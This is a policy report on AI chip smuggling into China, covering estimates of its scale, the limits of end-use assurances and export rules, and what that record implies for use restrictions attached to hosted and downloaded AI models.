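Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. On 3 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. He gave no figure in those remarks.

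Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most detailed attempt to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power, because one recent Blackwell chip can do the work of two or more H100s. The study makes one estimate by counting chips leaving the legal supply chain and another by counting chips on sale in China. Smuggled chips normally go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

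Epoch AI's diversion-based estimate starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed, such as the orders in the Thailand case. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then lowers this total because some accusations are false or exaggerated and some diverted chips may never have reached China. For Company-1, for example, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers got there.

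The study then scales the figure up to account for undiscovered smuggling. This requires a guess at the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that investigators and journalists have found. The median guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). The 90 per cent interval runs from 10 to 80 per cent, although a note in the study gives the upper end as 60 per cent.

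The estimated total depends heavily on this guess. Suppose, as a simplification, that 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reductions. If investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 520,000, close to the study's median of about 530,000 for this route. If they find a tenth, the total is 1.3 million, and if they find 80 per cent, it is about 160,000. Chip smuggling may not resemble tax evasion. Epoch AI argues that the detection rate for chips should be higher than for some other smuggling, because catching one repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the number of offenders who have never been caught is still unknown.

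Company-1 and Megaspeed account for about 89 per cent of the alleged H100-equivalents on the list, so the case for the diversion route depends mainly on an indictment that Liaw contests and a gap in stock that nobody has publicly explained.

The resale route multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With mid-range values of 75 dealers and 1,500 chips each, the total is about 112,000. The study assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers a reporter could find, and adding the rest raises the example to about 137,000. It also raises the upper limit of its assumed sales range for a few months of 2025, when the United States restricted an additional Nvidia chip. Over both years, the resale route gives a median of about 700,000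 H100-equivalents.

A simulation combines the two routes. Each of its many runs draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates both totals, and averages them with more weight on diversion. The median result is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that the median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

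The combined estimate's lower bound of 290,000 may be too high, and one nearer 200,000 would be easier to defend. The diversion route alone gives a lower bound of 180,000, and the resale route gives 230,000. The combined bound is higher because a very low draw for one route is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw for the other. That narrowing would be justified if the two estimates were independent, but they rely on much of the same journalism and have five cases in common.

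Other researchers have made similar estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives median estimates with 90 per cent intervals, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 |
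|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The studies disagree more about the chips' computing power than about their number, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers handled more of the newer chips. Their agreement on the number is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. An error in CNAS's assumptions about dealers would therefore affect all three.

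None of these totals is a failure rate for end-use assurances, because nobody has published how many chips buyers received after giving one. A crude substitute is to estimate the smuggled share after excluding large companies that are unlikely to be selling servers to smugglers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five large American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If smuggled chips made up 3 per cent of the world total, they made up about a tenth of what everyone else held. Epoch AI's interval would put that share between about 5 and 25 per cent.

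This is rough, because "everyone else" includes buyers inside the United States and Chinese companies using Chinese chips, and many of them never signed an end-use certificate. But it suggests that diversion of AI chips is far from negligible among customers other than the largest and most trusted.

### Customs and purchasing records

Trade statistics can be used to look for smuggling without relying on indictments or detection rates. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

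Chupilkin and colleagues used the same method to study trade with Russia, but the goods they studied appeared in the exporter's records and were missing from the importer's. The chips appear only in the importer's records. This makes sense if the smugglers have reason to hide the chips from Malaysian customs but not from Chinese customs, since selling them is legal in China.

Servers can disappear from export records when they are declared as something else. In October 2026, Malaysian officers intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers with AI chips that had been declared as electric components for re-export to another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). About 260 shipments of that size would account for the $3.2 billion gap.

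Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Countries usually record an import by where the goods were made and an export by where they are going next. If a factory in Malaysia builds an ordinary server and a dealer in Singapore sells it to China, the Chinese figures may show an import from Malaysia while the Malaysian figures show an export to Singapore. The totals also don't show which servers contained restricted chips. They are consistent with large-scale smuggling, as the study's title puts it, but they can't be used to identify a smuggler or show that anyone broke a signed promise. Adding the gap to the Company-1 figure could count some servers twice.

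C4ADS instead examined individual records and found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

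These amounts are tiny compared with the billions in the other studies, but the evidence is more specific because university purchasing records identify buyers and products, and shipping records show routes. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, so it almost certainly missed most of the trade. Its records also start too late in the supply chain to show what assurance the original buyer gave, or whether the seller had reason to doubt it.

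### The price of a smuggled chip

Smugglers can make a lot of money from a false assurance. Epoch AI suggests that chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One batch of about 2,000 chips cost roughly $50 million at the manufacturer's price and resold for $103 million, or about $52,000 a chip. Another dealer's 4,800 chips went from $180 million to $230 million, a mark-up of $50 million.

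If the brokers in the Company-1 case had resold all $2.5 billion of servers at the suggested mark-up, they would have made between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion above the cost of the servers, before paying for bribes, transport and dummy servers. All the penalties BIS imposed in 2025 added up to much less than that, so a fine of about the usual size would be a business expense for such a group.

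Prison is a more serious threat. The main charge in the Company-1 case carries up to 20 years in prison, which may have helped persuade Sun to plead guilty. The threat matters less to a defendant who stays in Taiwan, and hardly at all to a dealer in China whose sales break no local law.

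## What makes a paper assurance more reliable?

A paper assurance is more reliable when someone other than the buyer can check it, ideally before the goods ship. Even an unchecked certificate has some value, because lying on it can be a crime, and prosecutors may be able to prove the lie without finding the goods.

### The case for paper

Singapore is prosecuting a case of this kind. On 27 February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over purchases of servers thought to contain Nvidia chips. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out the allegations. Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, officers of the Aperia group of companies, allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. The third man, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that his own company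 would keep its servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer in April 2026 and Shi Bingzhe on 13 November. Shi was an officer of two firms that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). He faces 41 money-laundering charges. The case now covers five people and six companies. Wei pleaded not guilty in July, according to Hess's *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (2026).

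The fraud charges concern what the buyers told the suppliers, so prosecutors have to show that the buyers lied about the end user. They should not have to prove that any server reached China or that anyone broke American export law. If Aperia International sold the servers to other firms, its own invoices are evidence of those sales. The fraud charges also let the state pursue the money. The police have blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million, which they say Wei bought partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

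The wording of an assurance affects how easily prosecutors can use it. *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports a charge that Wei and Woon falsely told Supermicro that only the authorised recipients would get the servers. That statement is about the future, so a buyer who meant it when he signed and changed his mind a year later has broken a promise but may not have lied. A statement about the present, such as "we have no agreement to resell these servers", is easier to disprove, because one earlier contract or email is enough. A certificate should therefore include statements that are true or false on the day of signing, as well as promises.

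A certificate also commits the buyer to details that officials can check, such as a quantity, an address and a purpose. Bulgarian officials could have questioned the size of the Togolese rocket orders only because the papers named Togo. The certificate moves some liability to the signer as well. A seller has a good defence if it received a false statement and had no reason to doubt it, while the person who signed may face a criminal charge. This is fair to honest sellers, but it can tempt other sellers to collect the signature and ask nothing more.

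Singapore's case also shows the limits of a false-statement offence. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and the first charges came 15 months after the first alleged lie. The certificates may help convict the buyers, but they did not expose the fraud.

### Confirming the certificate and the delivery

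The easiest safeguard to add is asking the supposed issuer whether a certificate is genuine. The officer should use contact details that did not come from the applicant, since a forger can print their own telephone number on the letterhead. The officer should also ask what goods and quantities the issuer's copy lists, which would expose a real certificate that someone has altered or used twice.

This method has a mixed record. Bulgaria exposed the false Zambian certificate through its enquiries but missed the Togolese forgeries, perhaps because it asked Togo's embassy in Moscow rather than the ministry in Lomé. The method adds a few days' delay, and it fails against a bribed official or a front company with genuine papers.

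A seller may have no ministry to ask about a private buyer, but it can still try to locate the customer, as the chip manufacturer did in the Thailand case.

Delivery verification, in which the importing country's authorities confirm that the goods arrived, helps detect diversion on the way. Nigeria could not truthfully have certified the arrival of the weapons that were flown to Liberia in 2002. But verification would not have helped in the Company-1 case, because the servers allegedly reached Southeast Asia before going on to China.

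The certificate is more useful if the exporting government waits for it before allowing the next shipment. Suppose a dealer has a licence for 1,000 rifles in five shipments of 200. If each shipment has to wait for proof that the previous one arrived, a smuggler who diverts the first gets only 200 rifles. The disadvantage is delay. A six-month wait for these certificates is not unusual, and four such waits would spread the order over two years.

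### Conditions agreed before the sale

A government has the most influence over a buyer before approving the sale, so that is the time to obtain inspection rights. Inspection rights address promises broken after delivery. If the buyer refuses them, the exporter learns before shipping that it will not be able to check whether the buyer keeps its promises.

A stronger inspection clause than the one South Africa accepted in 2020 would let inspectors come at short notice, visit any site where the goods might be and switch on any computers. Smugglers have allegedly staged an inspection with dummy servers, which would be harder if inspectors could run a program on each machine. Exporters that require such a clause lose some sales because some governments refuse inspections, and the clause has little effect without staff to carry them out.

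For small arms, an exporter can require the buyer to destroy its old weapons before the new ones arrive. When an army replaces its rifles, the old ones become surplus, and the re-export clause in the new contract normally covers only the new ones. Old stocks are a source of diversion, as the age of many Islamic State weapons suggests. An inspector can confirm destruction in one visit but would have to monitor stored rifles for decades. Destroying the old rifles does not prevent diversion of the new ones, however. The buyer also loses a reserve, or whatever it could have earned by selling the old weapons, and its soldiers may be short of rifles during the change.

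Under a vetted-buyer programme, officials do most of their checking at the start. They examine a company in depth once, then let it buy without a separate licence for each order. This examination should expose front companies, which rarely have a credible history. The programme also gives an approved company a reason not to divert goods, because it could lose all future orders over a single diverted shipment.

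The United States designed such a scheme for AI data centres in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. Companies based elsewhere, except in countries under an American arms embargo, could get one for specified locations. BIS never enforced the rule and removed most of it from its regulations in November 2026, so the scheme offers no evidence about how well vetting works for AI chips.

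Vetting a company can miss an untrustworthy person inside it. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the manufacturer in the Company-1 case was part of the scheme, and vetting the company would probably not have revealed that.

A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the final recipient to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. This condition depends on the recipient's diligence. The rule also limits the seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships for use in the United States. Officials can check this limit against the seller's sales records without relying on the recipient's word, but it restricts only how many chips are shipped, not who uses them.

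### From serial numbers to location checks

Tracing by serial number makes denial harder, because a government whose certificate covers a particular missile cannot easily claim that the missile came from somewhere else. Marking is cheap, but tracing requires the exporter to keep its records for decades and somebody to find the weapon, and a sticker with a serial number is easy to move to another machine.

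A location check would let a chip report where it is without an inspector. One method measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a message and gets the reply 5 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

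A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than the cable allows, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy. Otherwise, another computer in Singapore could reply for it. The method is also imprecise enough that a chip in Kuala Lumpur could pass as one in Singapore, though a chip in Shanghai could not.

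The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make some kind of checks compulsory. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text of the defence bill in December.

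The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is looser than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism that can reliably show, as far as practicable, whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose location signals or periodic inspections. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Newsroom America also lists company attestations among the options, and if the department chose those, the law would mostly produce more signed statements.

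Accounts differ on whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. His account is plausible, because a company can have commercial reasons to oppose a rule it can follow.

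Even a perfect location check would miss remote misuse. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and the check will correctly show that every chip is in Malaysia.

### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, changed the Commerce Department's rules for both remote use and physical diversion. It describes Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and requires a licence to send advanced chips there or to transfer them within these countries. The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale.

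Chinese-owned buyers have needed a licence, wherever they are, since November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). A smuggler could avoid this requirement by using a Singaporean company that hid its connection to China, and the seller then had to decide whether to believe the company's statement about itself. Under the new rule, an ordinary Singaporean company needs a licence too, so a smuggler who hides a Chinese owner must also deceive a licensing officer or pass the company off as American.

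An officer deciding on a licence still reads the buyer's end-use certificate, as German officials did before approving the Heckler & Koch rifles. But the officer, who earns no commission on the sale, decides each case with access to watch lists and intelligence that the seller lacks, and can refuse the licence before the servers leave.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Under the part of the rule on remote use, an exporter now needs a licence for chips, wherever they are going, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure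 that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this control follows the chips through later sales and changes of use, even if the current holder took no part in the original export. But a seller still has to find out who a data centre's customers are, and will often rely on the data centre to tell it. The buyer's word therefore matters more in this half of the rule than in the one on the five countries.

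Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises objections about the choice of countries, the government's capacity to enforce the rule and the cost of compliance. The choice of countries is a serious problem because smugglers can move to countries that are not on the list. C4ADS had already traced shipments through two of these, Vietnam and India. The Commerce Department can add countries, but it will usually do so after chips have gone through them. The department also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which gives them a reason to police their own traders.

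Enforcement capacity is also a fair worry, since BIS has struggled to keep up with the checks it already does. A licensing officer with a long queue may approve a plausible application without much investigation. The licence requirement mainly burdens honest companies in the five countries, which must wait for a licence while a nearby American competitor does not. An American headquarters is also only a rough sign of reliability, since two of the three men charged over the Thai order are American citizens.

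The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about past remote-access arrangements "contestable", which is understandable given the position the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken since 2009. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule took effect before the public could comment, but it may still change because comments are open until 19 January 2027.

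### Detecting a breach and preventing one

Some of these additions can stop a bad sale. Others only reveal it afterwards.

| Addition | Prevents or detects | When it works | How a dishonest buyer gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the certificate | Prevents | Before the licence | Bribes an official or uses a front company |
| Vetting, or a licence for each sale | Prevents | Before shipment | Hides the real owner or customer |
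| Destroying old weapons | Prevents, for the old weapons only | Before delivery | Keeps some back |
| Delivery verification | Detects | Often months after shipment | Diverts the goods after they arrive |
| Inspection | Detects | On the day of the visit | Stages the visit, or sells later |
| Serial numbers | Detects | When somebody finds the goods | Removes or swaps the number |
| Location check | Detects | Potentially within a day | Rents the chip out remotely |

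A method that only detects breaches can still prevent later ones if it works quickly and the seller can act on the result. Suppose a buyer receives 100 servers a week and sends them all to China. If the seller finds out after a week, it can stop deliveries when about 100 servers have been diverted, compared with about 1,300 if it finds out after three months. In the Company-1 case, both inspections came months after the servers had allegedly left.

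A location check could shorten that delay to a day, but the House committee's text would only require it to detect that a chip had been diverted. The chip would keep working in China unless its maker had also designed it to stop. Licensing can keep the chip from getting there, but every honest buyer that needs a licence has to wait for one. A location check need not delay anyone.

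## What does this record imply for use restrictions passed down with AI models?

AI developers supply models in two main ways. They can host a model on their own or a partner's computers and let customers send it requests over the internet, or they can publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. Developers have attached use restrictions to both kinds of model and told customers to pass the restrictions on. The export-control record is discouraging for downloaded weights, because the developer cannot track them. It is less discouraging for hosted models, whose provider can see the requests and cut a customer off.

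### What the clauses require

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its older Gemma models, contain a true flow-down clause. Anyone who passes on one of these models, or a modified version, must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision in any agreement" about its use. They must also tell later users about the restrictions and give them a copy of the terms. A company that offers the model as an online service has the same duties.

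BigScience (2022), a research project that built a large language model, put almost the same clause in its Open RAIL-M licence. RAIL (Responsible AI License) is a family of licences that restrict how people use a model. According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes them, the restrictions also apply to anything derived from the model. Under Open RAIL-M, a customer must also "require all of Your users" to comply. The licence forbids uses including harassment, harmful disinformation and medical advice, but its list does not include weapons. A developer who used it to prevent weapons work would have to rely on its general ban on unlawful use, which would not cover lawful weapons work.

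Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires less of the customer. A company that builds a product on Llama 4 must supply a copy of the agreement, which incorporates Meta's use restrictions, but the agreement does not expressly require the company to put those restrictions in its own contracts. Meta relies instead on binding each holder directly, by treating use or distribution of the model as agreement to the terms. Google does this too, and its definition of Gemma covers the listed models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from".

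Google's terms for Gemma try to solve the privity problem. A dealer who buys a milling machine at auction owes nothing to the Danish firm that made it, but under Google's terms, someone who gets a copy of Gemma from a stranger and runs it has made an agreement with Google. A court might not accept that if the person had never seen the terms.

*Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023), a lawyer's reading of the BigScience licence, finds the flow-down clause vague. The clause, Mitchell writes, "isn't an obligation to enforce. It's an obligation to make enforceable." Suppose BigScience releases a model, a second company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a stranger. Mitchell cannot tell from the licence whether BigScience or the victim could sue the harasser, or whether the second company has to do anything. The Danish firm has the same difficulty when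 its distributor passes on a resale clause and then has no reason to enforce it.

Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence could oblige downstream developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected breaches, and could give victims a right to sue. The EU's template clause for exports already includes a duty to report. These changes would help against an identifiable company with assets, but a licence cannot help a developer find an anonymous user.

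### Which restrictions still apply

The two largest companies behind these licences have released newer models without them. On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents this as a benefit to developers, who can now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta did the same in August with a new open-weight model. The old terms still govern the older models. Google last revised its Gemma terms the day before it released Gemma 4, and Meta still listed its Llama licences in August 2026.

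RAIL licences also remain in use, but probably on a smaller share of models than before. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found them on 24 per cent of the 174,163 licensed models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in January 2024. A later study found that AI-specific licences of every kind, including RAIL, covered 19 per cent of licensed models there by April 2025. The two studies classified licences differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

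Competition may explain some of this, because a developer that restricts use asks its customers to read and pass on terms that a rival's model does not have. European exporters had the same problem with voluntary no-re-export clauses until the EU made the clause compulsory for all of them.

People who download Gemma 4 have therefore made no promise to Google about what they will do with it, so a safety argument cannot rely on such promises. Anyone who uses Gemma 4 through Google's own service, however, must follow Google's terms and its prohibited-use policy, according to a reply to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

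Terms for hosted models give the supplier more power. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may build products on its Claude models, but they and their users must follow its usage policy. A customer must answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of the model, and may not resell the service without approval. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules. If a third party sues Anthropic over a user's breach, the customer generally must cover the cost. This gives the customer a financial reason to monitor its users, which a distributor under an ordinary resale clause may lack.

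Having these contractual powers doesn't guarantee that they will be used. BIS has the power to put suspicious companies on its watch list, but in the Russia checks it often did so months late.

A developer's powers can also weaken when it sells through another company. Databricks, a data company that offers its customers models from several developers, lists each developer's licence and use policy and tells customers that they are responsible for complying. This passes the terms on without checking that anyone follows them. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's Vertex cloud service, Anthropic received data on how much each customer used the model but not on what the customer asked it. Those customers only had to make "reasonable efforts" to see that their own users complied. As with the EU template's "best efforts", a user's breach would not prove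 that the customer had broken its contract.

### What happens to the terms further down the chain

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often a model's licence terms carry over to software built on it. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub, where programmers share software, for code that used them. Some programs mention a model only in a comment, so the researchers checked that the code loaded it. They then compared the model's licence with the licences in the software project, using a table of which licences are compatible.

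Licences conflicted in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a project (35.5 per cent). In 109,214 of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, often with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive licence without them. Only 0.4 per cent of the links from models with AI licences led to a project that kept a licence of that kind.

The 35.5 per cent figure probably overstates the rate of broken licences. A project's licence normally covers the programmer's own code, and a program that loads Gemma by name need not contain Gemma. Whoever runs it may download the weights from Hugging Face, where the original terms are still attached. The result also depends heavily on which compatibility rules are used. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a set of rules from the EU, the conflict rate fell to 3.2 per cent, and an earlier academic set gave 1.1 per cent. Those figures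 are probably too low, because rules designed for ordinary software tend to miss restrictions on use.

None of the three figures measures harmful use, since a programmer may drop the terms from a recipe finder or copy them into a tool for fraud. The study does show that someone who reads only the project's licence will often not learn that the model has restrictions. American export law has a similar weakness, because the exporter must print a warning on its invoice but the first buyer need not repeat it to the next buyer.

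Modified models give better evidence of broken clauses, because they contain the original weights in altered form. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive as developers modified one another's models. The study also ranked licences by how early they appeared in these families of models, and seven of the first eight were versions of the Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licences. A developer who modifies an older Gemma model and releases it under a permissive licence has probably broken Google's terms, unless the restrictions appear somewhere else in the files.

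Most of this looks more like carelessness than deceit. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that choosing a different licence for the software would resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts they found. Programmers also drop terms that take almost no effort to keep. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examines permissive licences, which mainly require anyone redistributing the work to keep the licence text and a copyright notice. Even where the model's files contained both, only 5.75 per cent of the applications built on it kept the notice. Some of these applications may not have redistributed the model, and so had no duty to keep the notice. But if programmers rarely copy a short notice, a model's developer cannot assume that they will negotiate use restrictions with their own customers.

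### Exported goods and AI models compared

The table compares a milling machine with the two kinds of model. The middle column assumes that the developer hosts the model itself.

| Question | Exported machine | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier count the copies? | Yes, by serial number | Yes | No, only downloads from known sites |
| Can it locate them? | Sometimes, by visiting | Yes | No |
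| Can it take them back or switch them off? | Rarely | Yes, by ending access | No |
| Does a state stand behind the promise? | Often | Partly, through export and sanctions law | Seldom |
| Can it identify who made the promise? | Usually, though the buyer may be a front | The customer usually, the customer's users often not | Often not |
| Can it observe use? | Only during a visit | It sees requests, but not what people do with the answers | No |

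The main difference between weights and goods is that weights can be copied. If a factory sells its milling machine to Iran, an inspector who visits will find the machine missing. The shortfall in Megaspeed's stock of chips came to light in much the same way. Somebody who gives away a copy of a model still has the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing from their computers.

The developer also cannot work out how many copies exist. Google reported in April 2026 that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. But one company may account for thousands of those downloads, and anyone who downloads a model can pass it on to thousands of people who never visit the site.

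If Google or Meta ends the agreement over a breach, the user must delete the model, but neither company can confirm that the user has done so. Google and BigScience also reserve the right to restrict use remotely, but they cannot do that to a copy running on a computer that has no connection to them. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* tells people who download Llama that, unless they publish their material or send it to Meta, Meta "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs". Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* asks people to report violations, so Meta depends largely on tip-offs. A tip-off also started Singapore's server fraud investigation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) describes tools for tracking whether people obey AI licences as "severely lacking".

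A government that suspects a machine has gone to a missile factory can use export law against whoever holds it. An AI developer normally has only contract and copyright law. If the forbidden use is itself a crime, the police can act, but they could have done so without the licence. The main exception is restrictions on who may have access and where. Anthropic forbids customers to provide its services where American export or sanctions law prohibits it, so the American government can act against a customer who breaks that term, which is often not the case for breaches of Anthropic's wider usage policy.

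A company that hosts its own model can enforce use restrictions much better than any exporter can. Governments check very few shipments after delivery, and their inspectors may arrive months too late. A hosting provider can run every request through an automatic filter and suspend an account the same day. The number of firms in the chain also matters less, because even a request from a customer several resales away has to reach the provider's computers, and the provider can refuse it whether or not anyone passed the restrictions on.

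However, a provider can see a request without understanding its purpose. A drawing of a pump housing may look much like a drawing of a missile part, and a careful user can split a project into innocent-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. The provider may know which company owns the account but not who is typing. It cannot see what happens to an answer after sending it, and it cannot take the answer back.

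Rare misuse is also hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 do weapons work, and that its filter catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The filter then flags 90 real cases and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is doing weapons work. Somebody has to investigate about 10,000 accounts, and the provider may lose honest customers if it suspends them all first.

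If another company hosts the model, these advantages belong to that company. Meta lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the firms that host Llama. These hosts could monitor what customers ask the model, within the limits of their own contracts and privacy rules, but Meta could not. A developer who cites this monitoring in a safety argument needs evidence of how the host does it.

### A safety argument based on promises

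Suppose a developer sells a powerful model through resellers and argues, "Nobody will use our model for weapons work, because every customer has promised not to." This is true only if everyone who uses the model has made that promise and keeps it. The numbers in the rest of this example are invented unless stated otherwise.

A use restriction depends on four links between the developer and the person using the model. A reseller must put the restriction in its contract with a software company, which must put it in its contract with a client. The client must impose it on its staff, and the member of staff using the model must obey it. If each link works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all four work is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so the restriction fails in nearly one chain in five.

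A failed link means that the developer can't say that every user has made and kept the promise. It doesn't mean that anyone builds a weapon, since most people would never have tried. Assuming that each of four links holds 95 per cent of the time is generous compared with what happens to licences on GitHub.

For ordinary customers, it makes little difference whether the failures are independent. If they never coincide, all four links hold in 80 per cent of chains. If they always coincide, perhaps because the three firms copied the same defective contract and the staff never heard of the restriction, all four hold in 95 per cent. The answer for four links like these must lie between those two figures.

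The calculation also fails because a weapons maker can choose which resellers to go through. Suppose a reseller picked at random has a 5 per cent chance of being careless about the restriction. If the weapons maker tries 20 resellers, the chance that at least one is careless is 64 per cent, and with 50 it is 92 per cent. The men in the Thailand case allegedly did something similar when they returned under a second company's name after the first order failed. A customer for an AI model can do the same in an afternoon if all it needs is a new email address and a payment card.

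### What clean checks can show

The developer might answer that it has checked its customers and found no breaches. Suppose it checked 174 customers chosen at random, the same as the number of exports to China and Hong Kong that BIS selected for verification in fiscal year 2024, and that the checks would have exposed any breach.

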